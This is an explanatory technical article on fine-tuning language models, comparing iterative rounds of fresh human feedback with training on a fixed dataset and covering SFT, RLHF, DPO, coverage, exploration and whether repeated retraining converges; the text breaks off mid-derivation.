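# Fine-tuning language models in rounds with fresh human feedback, compared with training on a fixed dataset

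## What is being compared

Fine-tuning takes a pretrained language model, which has learned to continue text by training on a very large amount of it, and trains it further to answer requests the way people want. Much of the data comes from people, who write good answers for the model to imitate or choose the better of two answers it has produced. A developer can collect this feedback once, before fine-tuning, and train on the resulting fixed dataset. Alternatively, the developer can work in rounds, each time sampling responses from the current model, getting feedback on them, and updating the model.

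Comparing the two approaches is not straightforward, largely because researchers use the word "online" for several different alternatives to training on a fixed dataset, some of which involve no new human feedback.

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The policy assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

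### One prompt, two procedures

Suppose a developer uses the method that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes for OpenAI's InstructGPT, and one of the prompts is "Write to my landlord about the broken boiler". A contractor writes a good letter, and the developer trains the model to imitate it, along with demonstrations for other prompts, about 13,000 prompts in all. The trained model then writes between four and nine letters of its own, and a rater ranks them, which gives between six and 36 pairwise choices. The developer collects rankings for about 33,000 prompts in total and, if the dataset is strictly fixed, gathers no more feedback after that.

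The developer then keeps adjusting the policy towards the kind of letter that raters preferred. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts without human labels for this stage. The letters may grow firmer as training proceeds, until the policy opens with a threat of legal action. No rater has compared such a letter with a polite one, so the dataset contains no judgment of it.

With rounds, the developer starts the same way but puts the landlord prompt, or another like it, to the updated policy. Out come two letters, one of them threatening court. A rater picks the other. That choice goes into the pool, the developer updates the policy on the enlarged pool, and the next round begins. (InstructGPT itself was a mixed case: most of its comparisons concerned outputs of the supervised model, but some concerned outputs of later policies.)

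Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, write the loop down formally. The pool $D$ starts either empty or with a dataset from earlier work. In each of $T$ iterations the developer

1. updates a pair of policies on everything in $D$;
2. draws $m$ prompts, samples one response from each policy of the pair, and obtains a preference between the two;
3. adds the $m$ new comparisons to $D$.

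In one definition of the offline case, the responses come from whatever models were available before training, and nobody can query the source of preferences again once training begins.

The pool grows by $m$ comparisons each round, so a developer who runs five rounds and compares the result with a model from round one has changed both the source of the responses and the number of labels. A fair test gives both procedures the same number of labels. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) allows such a test. Its offline procedure gathers all its comparisons on responses from the starting policy, while the other procedures collect the same number on responses from policies that change during training.

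### How feedback becomes an update

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of a response that the developer supplies as a target. Its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the target, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. A token that the policy gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and a token given 0.5 adds about 0.69. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is the same loss used in pretraining, except that developers leave the prompt tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to answer requests rather than write them. SFT on complete demonstrations from a teacher is also called behaviour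 cloning.

Judging two letters is often easier than writing one, and this is the appeal of preference comparisons. To turn choices into numbers, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a hidden score $r$ and the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

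If the polite letter scores 2 and the threatening one scores 1, the difference is 1, and a rater picks the polite letter with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because the scores have no zero point and are meaningful only relative to each other.

Nobody observes the scores, so the developer fits a reward model to the choices. This is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. With $y_w$ for the response that the rater chose and $y_l$ for the one the rater passed over, the loss is

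$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

In the boiler example, this loss increases by 0.31 if a rater picks the polite letter and by 1.31 if the rater picks the threat. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together and eventually reverses their order.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy to score well, with a penalty for moving too far from where it began:

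$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the model after SFT. The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty is used because it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from settling on a single high-scoring answer.

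How strongly it does so depends on $\beta$. The policy that maximises the objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose only our two letters exist, the reference policy writes each half the time, and their scores are 2 and 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy writes the higher-scoring letter 88% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.33. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds in favour of that letter are about 22,000 to one, which is good if the scores are right.

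Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the expression for the best policy for $r$, which gives the reward as $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put into the Bradley-Terry formula, that term cancels, because both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

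$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $s_\theta$ replaces the reward model's score. It is positive for a response that training has made more likely than it was under the reference policy, and negative for one that training has made less likely.

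DPO can be trained online or offline, because nothing in its formula requires the preference pairs to be old. People often class it as offline and RLHF as online because the RLHF objective averages over responses that the policy writes during training, while the DPO loss averages over a list of pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that makes new pairs at every step. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest and lowest scorers become the pair. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) run IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss, both online and offline. They use the same formula and the same set of hyperparameters, and change only where the responses come from.

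### Four choices inside the word "online"

Training methods differ in who or what writes the responses. Data is on-policy if the current policy wrote it and off-policy if it came from any other source, including an earlier version of the same model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, separate this question from whether the dataset is fixed or new data keeps arriving. *BPO* (2024) does too, calling a method online if it trains on samples from intermediate models, but on-policy only if the samples always come from the policy being trained. Lambert notes that in preference tuning, "on-policy" has come to include responses from the model before any preference training. A fixed dataset can be on-policy in this looser sense, but in the strict sense it stops being on-policy after the first update.

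Whether the labels are new is a separate question, and the word "online" does not settle it because its definition varies. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "online RLHF" to mean that the developer can collect additional preference data during training. *Humanline* (2025) uses "online alignment" to mean sampling from the policy and labelling the samples with a learned reward model, a program that checks answers, or some other source. A method that labels new samples with a learned reward model, but cannot collect more preference data, is online only by the second definition.

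Developers also choose how often to update the policy. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) distinguishes purely on-policy training, which updates the policy immediately on each new sample and never reuses data, from a batched version, which collects a dataset's worth of responses and may pass over it several times before sampling again. Asghari and colleagues collect comparisons in batches of 64, and update the policy after every batch in their online procedure but only after 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons, in their "periodic" one.

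Finally, a new round can continue from the last model or restart from an earlier one. In the periodic procedure of Asghari and colleagues, each round resets the policy and reward model to their initial parameters and trains both again on all the comparisons so far. The last policy affects the new one only through the responses it contributed. Their online procedure instead continues training the current policy and reward model. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic point out in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they use "online" for the restarting kind.

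The KL penalty in a round can measure distance from a policy other than the one the round starts with. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) analyses a procedure in which the penalty always measures distance from the original reference policy, so it applies to the total change over all rounds. Asghari and colleagues measure distance from a running average of the policy's recent parameters, which limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it ends up from the start.

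### Fresh responses are not fresh labels

The distinction between responses and labels matters most to a developer with a budget for raters. A frozen reward model can score a fresh response, such as a letter the policy has just written, but it extrapolates the score from choices that raters made about other letters before training. If none of those letters contained a legal threat, the reward model may rate a letter with one highly, and scoring ten thousand more such letters will not correct the mistake. A rater who rejects one adds information that the dataset lacked.

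In *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, Sun (2023) says that people would ideally give feedback on every response in RLHF. Since that costs too much, developers collect a fixed set of preferences and use a reward model in place of the raters. Tang and colleagues follow this approach. Their online method relies on a model fitted to the same comparisons that their offline method trains on directly. Their experiment therefore tests which method makes better use of the same human feedback, but it doesn't show whether developers should collect new feedback from raters.

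Researchers disagree on whether RLHF with a frozen reward model is online or offline. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, counts it as online, but notes that some studies call it offline because, they argue, a static model cannot faithfully represent the environment. Either label is fine as long as the reader knows which feedback was new.

SFT can also use fresh responses without fresh human feedback. In rejection sampling, which Lambert describes, the policy writes perhaps 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the developer runs SFT on the best without anyone having read them. Fresh human labels for SFT would mean that a person reads the policy's responses and corrects them.

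Some judges fall between the frozen reward model and the human rater because they bring in outside information but are not people. Dong and colleagues use a preference model trained on a broad mix of public datasets. In online AI feedback, described in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a prompted language model chooses between two responses from the current policy. Asghari and colleagues imitate human feedback more closely. They replace the raters with a large reward model, itself trained on human feedback, and train a separate, smaller reward model on its choices. These labels count as new because they can give the smaller model information about the larger one that it could not have had before. However, a simulated rater of this kind cannot reproduce a change in standards, because it applies the same standards in every round.

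| Kind of study | Responses | Labels | Who or what gives the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations; DPO on stored comparisons | Old | Old | People or a model, before training |
| RLHF, online DPO or rejection sampling with a frozen reward model (Tang and colleagues) | Fresh | New scores, no new judgments | A model fitted to the fixed comparisons |
| Rounds with a ready-made preference model (Dong and colleagues) | Fresh | New, but not human | A model fitted to other human and AI judgments |
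| Online AI feedback | Fresh | New, but not human | A prompted language model |
| Rounds with a simulated rater (Asghari and colleagues) | Fresh | New, but not human | A larger model in place of people |
| Rounds with human raters (Bai and colleagues) | Fresh | New and human | People comparing responses |
| SFT on corrections | Fresh drafts | New and human | People rewriting the policy's responses |

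## Why a fixed dataset can fall short, in theory

The oldest argument for training on a model's own outputs comes from robotics, where engineers train a controller to copy an expert driver. The controller's steering determines which part of the road it sees next. If the car drifts towards the verge, the controller sees a view that is missing from its training examples, because the expert never drifted. A language model has the same problem because each token it writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one. During SFT it learns to continue a letter that a contractor has half written, but in use it has to continue a letter that it has half written itself.

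### Compounding errors

Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. At the points that the expert reached, the learner picks the wrong action with average probability $\varepsilon$. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ the learner and $\pi^*$ the expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems really are this bad. To see how, take 50 steps and an average error rate of 1%, and put all the error in the first step. The learner then goes wrong at once with probability $50 \times 0.01 = 0.5$. If it can never get back, it loses all 50 steps half the time, or 25 on average, which equals $T^2\varepsilon$.

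Spreading the errors evenly does less damage. A learner that never recovers is right at step $t$ only if all its choices up to then were right, which has probability $0.99^t$. Over 50 steps it makes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{50}\big(1-0.99^t\big) \approx 10.9$$

wrong steps on average, while a learner that recovers at once makes $50 \times 0.01 = 0.5$. If the task doubles to 100 steps, the first figure rises to 37.2 and the second only to 1.

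Ross and colleagues also prove a bound for the better case. They measure $\varepsilon$ at the points that the learner itself reaches, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

With $u = 1$, this gives the 0.5 in the example. If the learner can't recover from a mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before. The learner therefore needs both a low error rate in the situations its own actions lead to and a task where it can recover from mistakes.

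Rounds can supply the first of these. The method that Ross and colleagues propose, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions.
2. The policy performs the task. In early rounds the expert can take some of the actions, so that a poor policy does not waste time in irrelevant situations.
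3. For every point that the policy reached, the expert supplies the action they would have taken there.
4. The developer adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole pool.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for $N$ rounds, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

If $N$ grows roughly in proportion to $uT$, at least one of the policies satisfies the better bound, up to an added constant. The error rate in that bound is the best single policy's error rate on all the situations the successive learners visited over the $N$ rounds, so it is small only if one policy can imitate the expert in all of them. The proof also assumes unlimited data in each round and a strongly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), which large neural networks do not have.

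For the landlord letter, DAgger would require a person to read the model's draft and, at each point, supply the word they would have written next. Having the person rewrite the draft approximates this with less work, and researchers have tried similar data collection with language-model agents. But in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) doubt that the argument carries over to language models, because a model that cannot delete tokens has no obvious way to recover from a mistake. A threat in the first line stays in the letter, whereas a clumsy phrase does little harm to the sentences after it, so the right value of $u$ depends on the kind of error.

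### When demonstrations are enough

There is a more basic objection. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the $T^2$ is not an unavoidable price of learning offline. The older analysis counted the share of wrong steps and took no account of the fact that a longer demonstration contains more examples. Foster and colleagues instead analyse the logarithmic loss, which is the usual SFT loss. Let $R$ be the largest possible total reward, $n$ the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies that the learner could represent. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner falls short of the expert by at most

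$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The shortfall depends on the number of steps, $T$, only through $R$. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$.

The proof bounds the probability that the learner departs from the expert at least once during the task. The two follow the same path until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whether the expert or the learner is acting. Demonstrations therefore contain evidence of how often the learner will depart, and a departure lowers the total reward by at most $R$. With log loss, the bound on this probability shrinks as $1/n$, however long the task.

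In the worked example, a 1% error rate over 50 steps gives a 39% chance of at least one departure. Keeping that chance at 39% over 100 steps requires an error rate of 0.5%. At that rate, a learner that never recovers makes 21.6 wrong steps on average, about twice the 10.9 it made over 50 steps at 1%. If the error rate had stayed at 1%, it would make 37.2 wrong steps over 100 steps. Errors still compound within each attempt, but they are rarer because the demonstrations are longer.

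Foster and colleagues also construct a problem on which no method, online or offline, can guarantee a shortfall that shrinks faster than $T/n$, even though mistakes there are easy to recover from. So without further assumptions, asking the expert for fresh answers is not always better than training on a fixed set of demonstrations.

These results hold only if the model can represent the expert's policy exactly and uses the same parameters at every step, so that a longer task does not require a larger class of policies. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, meet the second condition. The first is less plausible when the expert is a person, who may draw on knowledge that the model lacks. The expert must also be deterministic for the shortfall to shrink as $1/n$. If the expert varies, as human writers do, the shortfall shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and in the worst case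 the learner again needs on the order of $T^2$ demonstrations. Fresh answers do not remove that worst case.

Online learning can still do better for reasons that have little to do with length. In a two-step example from the same paper, the expert chooses its first action by a very complicated rule, but there is a simple way to repair a bad first action in the second step. A learner with a fixed dataset has to learn the complicated rule, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows with the rule's complexity. DAgger can skip the rule and learn the repair from a few episodes. Foster and colleagues call this construction "somewhat contrived".

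In experiments that mostly agree with the theory, Foster and colleagues trained networks to imitate other networks of the same design. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitators did not get noticeably worse as the task grew longer. They did get worse on a small language task, closing open brackets in the right order, which Foster and colleagues attribute to the more complex policy that longer strings require.

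### Responses that never appear in the data

Preference training has a related problem. Comparisons constrain a policy only on the responses that raters saw, and the policy may learn to write different ones. A dataset's coverage is how well it represents the responses that the trained policy will produce.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare how much coverage DPO and RLHF need. Both methods start from the same fixed comparisons, and RLHF here uses a frozen reward model, so neither gets fresh human labels. Song and colleagues assume that the compared responses came from the reference policy. Global coverage then means that some constant $C$ satisfies

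$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C$$

for every policy $\pi$. In practice, the reference policy must give every possible response at least some minimum probability. Local coverage asks for the same inequality only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

Suppose the landlord prompt has only three possible responses: a polite letter, a firm one and one that threatens court. The reference policy writes each of the first two half the time and never writes the third, so raters compare only polite letters with firm ones. Their choices imply that the polite letter scores 1 higher. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes the polite letter 73% of the time and the firm one 27%. Another policy could write them 7.3% and 2.7% of the time and threaten court in the other 90%. Both policies have the same DPO loss, because the loss here depends only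 on the ratio between the probabilities of the polite and firm letters.

This example depends on comparisons revealing only differences between scores. Song and colleagues instead assume that DPO's implied scores for the two familiar letters are almost right in absolute terms, and they show that DPO can still fail. If both implied scores are 0.1 too low, the two letters together receive only $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5%, of the probability. The remaining 9.5% must go to the threat. Since the reference policy never writes the threat, the KL divergence is infinite, and so is the shortfall on the objective DPO is meant to optimise.

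A real language model gives every response some probability above zero, but the problem remains. If the reference policy writes the threat once in a million letters, a dataset of 30,000 comparisons has about a 6% chance of containing it. Training can also move a policy far from the reference policy. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) note in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that the KL divergence can exceed 25 in RLHF. At a KL divergence of 25, a typical response from the trained policy is about 70 billion times as probable as it was under the reference policy.

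RLHF computes the KL penalty on letters that the current policy writes, so the penalty rises once the policy starts to threaten court. DPO lacks this safeguard because it evaluates the policy only on the stored pairs. Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the RLHF policy ends up at a KL divergence of at most $2R'/\beta$ from the reference, so local coverage is enough. With either global or local coverage, the shortfall is at most proportional to the coverage constant times the root-mean-square error of the scores on the reference policy's responses. The local constant is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller.

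How much protection this gives depends on $\beta$. Suppose scores must lie between $-5$ and 5, and the reward model makes the worst possible mistake, giving the threat 5, the polite letter $-4$ and the firm one $-5$. These scores fit the raters' choices perfectly. If the reference policy writes the threat once in a million letters, RLHF produces it about 1% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 99% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on the KL divergence still allows the ratio between the two policies to become exponentially large.

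The DPO loss provably fails to exclude bad policies, but this does not mean that training will usually find one. In practice, what a model learns about one response carries over to similar ones. Song and colleagues simulated this with 100 responses described by 16 shared features, and gave DPO comparisons among only 50 of them. DPO still raised the probability of the best response, even though it was not among the 50. When they used 500 responses with no shared features and compared only half, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half without any evidence that those responses were good.

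Song and colleagues also tested the safeguard by itself, by adding to DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled responses. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred 50% of the model's summaries to the reference summaries, up from 44% with DPO alone, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. The model still performed worse than with full RLHF, which they take as a sign that coverage may not explain all of RLHF's advantage.

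### Finding the responses worth labelling

The KL penalty keeps the policy away from the unfamiliar third letter whether that letter is good or bad. If it were the best of the three, training on the fixed dataset couldn't show that. Someone would have to write the letter and a rater would have to judge it.

Xiong and colleagues analyse this situation mathematically, assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and response. With a fixed dataset, their method subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each estimated reward, so that the policy avoids responses that the data provides little information about. The resulting policy is nearly as good as any policy that the dataset covers well. This guarantee is weak when the comparison is with a policy that the dataset covers badly, even if that policy is the best one.

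With fresh labels, the initial dataset doesn't need good coverage. In each round, one policy is chosen to perform as well as possible given the data so far. A second policy differs from it in the direction where the reward is most uncertain, within a limit on the KL divergence. People then compare responses from the two. With only $d$ features, each surprising comparison reduces the uncertainty, so the uncertainty can stay large for only a limited number of rounds. Xiong and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy grows roughly as $d^2/\epsilon^2$, so halving $\epsilon$ takes about four times as many labels. For a neural network, however, nobody has an exact formula for the uncertainty, so developers have to rely on substitutes such as choosing the best of several samples as the second response.

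Simply sampling from the current policy and asking raters may not be enough. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove this for online DPO with only two possible responses and one new comparison per round. For small $\beta$, they construct a reference policy that gives the better response a very low probability. For at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

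rounds, there is then a substantial chance that every policy the method produces falls short of the best by $1/8$ or more. This comes to about 260 rounds at $\beta = 0.02$ and 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. The raters are available throughout, but the policy never shows them the response that would change its course. Offline DPO fails on the same example.

Xie and colleagues propose a remedy, XPO, which draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy. It also adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of the reference responses drawn so far. This raises the probability of other responses, so the policy becomes more likely to produce ones that raters have not yet rejected. The number of comparisons XPO needs depends on coverage by the best possible sampling distribution, not by the reference policy. If only two responses are possible, a distribution that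 picks each half the time covers both, however rarely the reference policy produces the better one.

XPO's guarantee assumes that the policy class contains the best policy, that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the developer can minimize the new loss. Minimizing it gets harder as $\beta$ shrinks, which is when exploration matters most. Still, the result shows that rounds can beat a fixed dataset with the same number of labels if the developer chooses carefully what raters label. In the two-response example, a well-designed fixed dataset could do as well, since the developer could show raters both responses. Real prompts have far too many possible responses to show raters all of them, and the developer does not know before training which ones will matter.

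### Why sampling helps when it adds no information

Online methods have often done better than offline ones in experiments that used the same human labels. This is puzzling when the online method is RLHF with a frozen reward model, because neither the reward model's scores nor the policy's samples provide new information about the raters.

Swamy and colleagues first prove that, under ideal conditions, the two approaches should give the same result. A policy can serve as a reward model, with the log-probability it gives a response used as that response's score. Suppose policies and reward models can represent exactly the same set of scores, and there is no reference policy. Fitting a reward model to the comparisons is then the same problem as fitting a policy directly, with the same solutions. Reinforcement learning on the fitted reward, with a bonus for varied responses, returns the policy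 whose log-probabilities match those scores. Direct fitting finds the same policy. With a reference policy, the same argument makes RLHF equivalent to DPO, provided the model can represent the solutions.

This equivalence holds regardless of coverage, which seems to contradict Song and colleagues, but the two papers make different assumptions. Song and colleagues limit the reward model's scores but not the scores that DPO implies, so the two methods no longer choose from the same set. Swamy and colleagues also assume perfect optimisation.

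A similar result holds for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In SPIN, the policy learns to prefer the demonstration to a response it has just written. For a simple version of SPIN, the average update is identical to that of ordinary SFT. Lowering the probability of the policy's own samples, each with equal weight, has no effect on average because the probabilities of all responses must sum to 1. Fresh responses therefore help here only if someone judges or corrects them.

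To explain why online methods nevertheless do better, Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a response can be easier to learn than producing one. A rater's preference among letters to a landlord may depend only on whether the letter mentions the boiler, asks for a repair and stays civil, whereas a policy has to generate every word. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when the network is large enough to represent complicated ones. The comparisons may therefore be enough to learn a simple reward but too few to learn a good policy directly. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy that is optimal for that reward, which takes more computation but no more labels. On this view, RLHF searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies.

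A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports several tests of this idea on summarisation. The reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the DPO policy, and both methods used the DPO loss, but the online method still did better. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of up to 25 summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

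If the idea is right, the advantage of online training should also disappear when judging is no easier than writing. In one test, the summaries were only two words long, so there was little writing to learn. Online training improved the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%. In another, the reward was each summary's overlap with a hidden human summary, which a reward model cannot judge well without knowing the human summary. The score was 0.354 for offline DPO and 0.352 after online training. Both results fit the prediction, but each test also changed the task in other ways. All the tests used one dataset and one family of fairly small models. Swamy and colleagues present their explanation as the one their experiments failed to refute.

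If this is right, a developer with a fixed set of comparisons should usually fit a reward model to it and train the policy against that model. This training can reach a point where the policy has nothing more to learn from the reward model, and the developer then needs fresh labels.

In the example of the three letters, the good policy and the one that threatens court action 90% of the time had the same DPO loss on the fixed dataset, but a single new label can separate them. Suppose a rater sees a threatening letter next to a polite one and chooses the polite one. If the reference policy writes the threat once in a million letters, this label adds about 0.5 to the good policy's loss and 15.6 to the threatening policy's. Another comparison between a polite letter and a firm one would have left their losses equal.

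## Whether repeated rounds converge or drift, in theory

Each round produces a new model, which writes the responses for the next round. If $\theta_t$ stands for the model's parameters after $t$ rounds, a round is a map $G$ with $\theta_{t+1} = G(\theta_t)$. Over repeated rounds, the model may reach a point where another round changes nothing, enter a cycle, or keep moving in one direction. The outcome depends largely on how strongly the model affects its own future training data.

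### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that influence what they predict. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that appears once model $\theta$ is in use. Retraining then finds the best model for the data that the last model brought about:

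$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable model under three conditions:

- **Sensitivity.** If the parameters move by some distance, the data distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon$ times that distance.
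- **Smoothness.** The gradient of the loss changes by at most $L$ times any change in the data or the parameters.
- **Strong convexity.** The loss curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least $\gamma$.

Together these give

$$\|G(\theta) - G(\theta')\| \le \frac{\varepsilon L}{\gamma}\,\|\theta - \theta'\|$$

If the factor $\varepsilon L/\gamma$ is below 1, a round brings any two models closer together. Exactly one model is then stable, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most $\varepsilon L/\gamma$.

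A one-dimensional example from *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows what happens on either side of the limit. Let $\theta$ be the firmness of the letters that a model writes to landlords, and suppose users get used to firm letters, so that they want a firmness of $1 + \varepsilon\theta$. With $L = \gamma = 1$, retraining sets the new firmness to whatever users currently want. If $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and the model starts at 0, the firmness goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and settles at 2. If $\varepsilon = 1.2$, it goes to 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and 7.44, and never settles. There is a stable point at $-5$, but retraining moves away from it. A factor above 1 removes the guarantee of convergence, though other problems with the same constants may still settle.

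Retraining can also swing back and forth. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the data is 0 whenever $\theta$ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, as if users who got firm letters asked for gentle ones and vice versa. The model alternates between 1 and 0 forever, although ½ would have given the lowest loss.

Even a stable model need not be the best one. Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability of 60% plus a fifth of the amount by which a published forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 62.5% is stable, because it makes itself exactly right. But a forecast of 66.7% has a lower expected squared error, 0.2333 against 0.2344, even though heads then comes up only 63.3% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. (Whether anyone benefits from a more lopsided coin is a separate matter.)

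Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together when the model has little influence on the data. They can be far apart when the model has more influence. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable model is the worst one available, and retraining converges to it if $\varepsilon L/\gamma$ is between ½ and 1.

Language models fail at least two of the conditions. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) applies the theory to rounds of RLHF, with the reward model as $\theta$. The policy trained against the reward model writes the responses that raters judge next. A small change in the reward model can greatly change the best policy, so the sensitivity condition generally fails. For example, suppose the reference policy writes a polite letter and a firm one equally often, and the KL coefficient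 $\beta$ is 0.01. If the reward model scores the polite letter 0.05 above the firm one, the best policy writes the polite letter 99.3% of the time. If it scores the polite letter 0.05 below, that share falls to 0.7%. With $\beta = 1$, the same change in scores moves the share only from 51.2% to 48.8%, so a stronger KL penalty makes the rounds less volatile.

Strong convexity, which the proof for DAgger also assumes, fails for large neural networks. Perdomo and colleagues show that without it, retraining can alternate for ever at any positive $\varepsilon$, even when the model barely affects its data. Their basic theorem also assumes unlimited data in each round. With finite samples, retraining reaches only the neighbourhood of the stable point, and the sample size in their proof grows exponentially with the data's dimension.

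The theorem also requires the map $D$ to stay the same over time, so that a given model always produces the same data. This assumption fails if raters change their standards between rounds. The theorem therefore does not establish whether rounds will converge for language models.

### Training on the answers people pick

Results are more definite for a simple kind of round, in which people choose among the model's answers and the developer runs SFT on the chosen ones.

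Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often, and people who see both prefer A 70% of the time. In each round, the model gives two answers to each prompt, a person picks one, and the next model learns to reproduce the picks. If A's share is $p$, its share in the next round is

$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\times 0.7$$

The first term covers the cases where both samples are A, and the second those where the samples differ and the person picks A. A's share rises from 50% to 60%, 69.6% and then 78.1% over three rounds, and reaches 99.1% after ten. People choosing between A and B still pick B 30% of the time in every round, but such pairs soon become rare. The result is the same whether each person picks B 30% of the time or 30% of people always pick B, though in the second case a large minority loses the answer it prefers.

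Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a general version. A person chooses among $K$ samples, picking each with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score. The model can represent any distribution and learns from unlimited data. If $r_*$ is the highest score that the first model's answers can reach, then

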